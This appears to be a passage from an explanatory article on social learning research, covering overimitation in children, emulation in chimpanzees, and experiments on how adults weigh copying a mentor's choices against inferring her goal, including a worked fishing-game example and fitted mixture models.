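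Overimitation is also far from universal. In the study of schoolchildren, 62% did it at least once, while in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* only 28% of 80 children copied the useless act. Culture may also matter. In *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* (Berl and Hewlett, 2015), children of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Congo Basin, overimitated far less than children of the Ngandu, neighboring farmers. But a review, *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, reports that San hunter-gatherer children in southern Africa overimitated as often as preschoolers in Brisbane.

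### The limits of puzzle boxes

The overimitation experiments with hunter-gatherer children in that review all used puzzle boxes, which are unlike the tasks that children need to learn. A useless step takes a few seconds and the prize may be a sticker, whereas a child learning to hunt or prepare food practices for years among people she knows. How often children copy a stranger's useless step is therefore a poor guide to how they learn such skills.

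The comparison between species is also uneven, because Horner and Whiten's children watched a member of their own species and the chimpanzees did not.

The main problem in studying transfer is that researchers usually test learners on the same device they saw demonstrated. Horner and Whiten changed only whether the walls were transparent. A stronger test would change the mechanism, perhaps so that the top hole released the reward. A learner who had copied the whole sequence might then succeed by luck, while one who had learned to skip the top hole would have to change approach.

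Experiments can separate copying an action from reproducing its result, which is called emulation. In *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, a peanut lay at the bottom of a tube and would float up if the tube filled with water. Some chimpanzees saw a model spit water into the tube. Others saw water go in from a bottle, so they had to produce the same result with an action nobody had shown them. As its title indicates, the study found evidence of emulation.

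### When adults copy and when they infer

With adults, researchers can fit a mathematical model of each strategy to every choice a person makes. Copying and inferring goals usually predict the same choice, so the experiment needs situations where they differ. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025), in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, used a fishing game. Only one kind of fish earns points at any time, and a mentor knows which one. Suppose the boats catch fish at these rates:

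| Boat | Trout | Perch | Pike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Blue | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Green | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The mentor must choose between green and blue, and takes green. The valuable fish must be trout or pike, since she would have taken blue to catch perch. Next she takes red over blue. Red never catches pike, so she is after trout. She then takes green over blue again. When the learner must choose between green and red, a copier picks green, the mentor's latest and most frequent choice, while a learner who has inferred her goal picks red, which catches trout four times as often as green.

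Among 226 adults, 62% of choices in such situations followed the goal. The model that fitted best was a mixture:

$$P(a) = \omega\, P_{\text{goal}}(a) + (1-\omega)\, P_{\text{copy}}(a)$$

Here $P_{\text{goal}}$ comes from inferring the valuable fish, $P_{\text{copy}}$ favors the mentor's last choice, and $\omega$, the weight on goals, was about 0.64. Making the fish worth ten times as much did not change $\omega$. This is evidence against the idea that people infer goals only when the stakes justify the effort, although inferring them in this game may have taken little effort.

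The reliability of each strategy does seem to matter. Levy and colleagues adapted their game from one with slot machines and colored tokens in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019). Charpentier and colleagues varied how often the valuable token switched and how clearly the machines differed. More frequent switches make past choices a worse guide, while the difference between machines affects how useful it is to know the goal. In Charpentier and colleagues' model, $\omega$ rises and falls from trial to trial with the reliability of the goal inference.

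This model predicted 76.5% of choices in one group of 30 adults and 74.9% in a second. The best model that only copied predicted about 71%, and the best that only inferred goals about 68%. In the first group, the weight on goals averaged 0.60 when tokens switched often and the machines were clear, and 0.47 when tokens were stable and the machines were less clear. People therefore shifted between the strategies but did not abandon either. The published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), concludes that the brain gives more control to whichever strategy is more reliable.

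The average weight people give to their own experience versus watching others can hide large differences between individuals. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (Charpentier, Wu and colleagues, 2024), some of the 619 participants adjusted the balance as reliability changed, but others used a fixed mixture, relied on a single source or did not learn at all.

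These games change the options but not the surroundings. *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing transfer. In its first experiment, 150 people predicted the moves of a virtual predator through a series of different environments. The predator always preferred the same one of three features, such as blue trees. A model that predicted moves from the predator's goal fitted people's answers much better than one that used its past moves. A mixture of the two fitted best, with an average weight of 0.87 on the goal. This is good evidence that people carry inferred goals into new places. But the researchers had told people that the predator preferred one of the features, and people were predicting its behavior rather than learning a skill from it.

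Observers can also infer the *value* of an action, which falls between copying the action and inferring the goal behind it. *Representational exchange in human social learning* (Wu, Vélez and Cushman, 2022) distinguishes this from copying a policy and from inferring the reward behind an action. Suppose a friend always orders the spicy soup. A copier orders it too, and someone who infers value concludes that the soup is good. Someone who infers the reward concludes that she likes spicy food, and can guess what she would order in a restaurant without soup.

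Najar and colleagues had already fitted similar models to the same people in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (2020). In their account, seeing someone choose an option acts like a small reward for that option, so people do more than repeat the choice, but they need not know what it was for.

### When each strategy pays

Levy and colleagues also simulated the fishing game to find out when inferring goals works better than copying. The advantage of inferring goals grew as the boats became more predictable. The advantage over a copier that gradually learns the mentor's habits was largest when the valuable fish changed every five to ten days. When changes were rarer, the copier had time to learn the right choices, and when they were very frequent, neither strategy was reliable.

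Copying is more useful when nobody can see why an act works. Vélez, Wu and Cushman (2022), in *Representational exchange in social learning*, give the example of cinchona bark, which people used against malaria without knowing why it worked. It can make sense to copy even a step that looks useless. Suppose a recipe for a poisonous root includes ten minutes of work with no visible effect, and skipping it might spoil food that took eight hours to gather. The step is worth copying if there is more than about a 2% chance that it matters. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* makes the related point that conventions and rituals are hard to discover through individual practice.

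Emulation works better when the learner can see the mechanism or cannot perform the demonstrated action. A chimpanzee without a bottle, for example, can still raise the peanut by spitting water. Inferring rewards also helps when the learner and the demonstrator want different things. As *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* points out, an observer can use another person's choices to learn what the options offer, then choose according to her own preferences.

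*Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) reports preliminary evidence that people also combine the two strategies, by inferring what others want and using this to decide whom to imitate. For example, a newcomer who finds a cook with similar tastes can copy the whole recipe, including steps that neither of them can explain.
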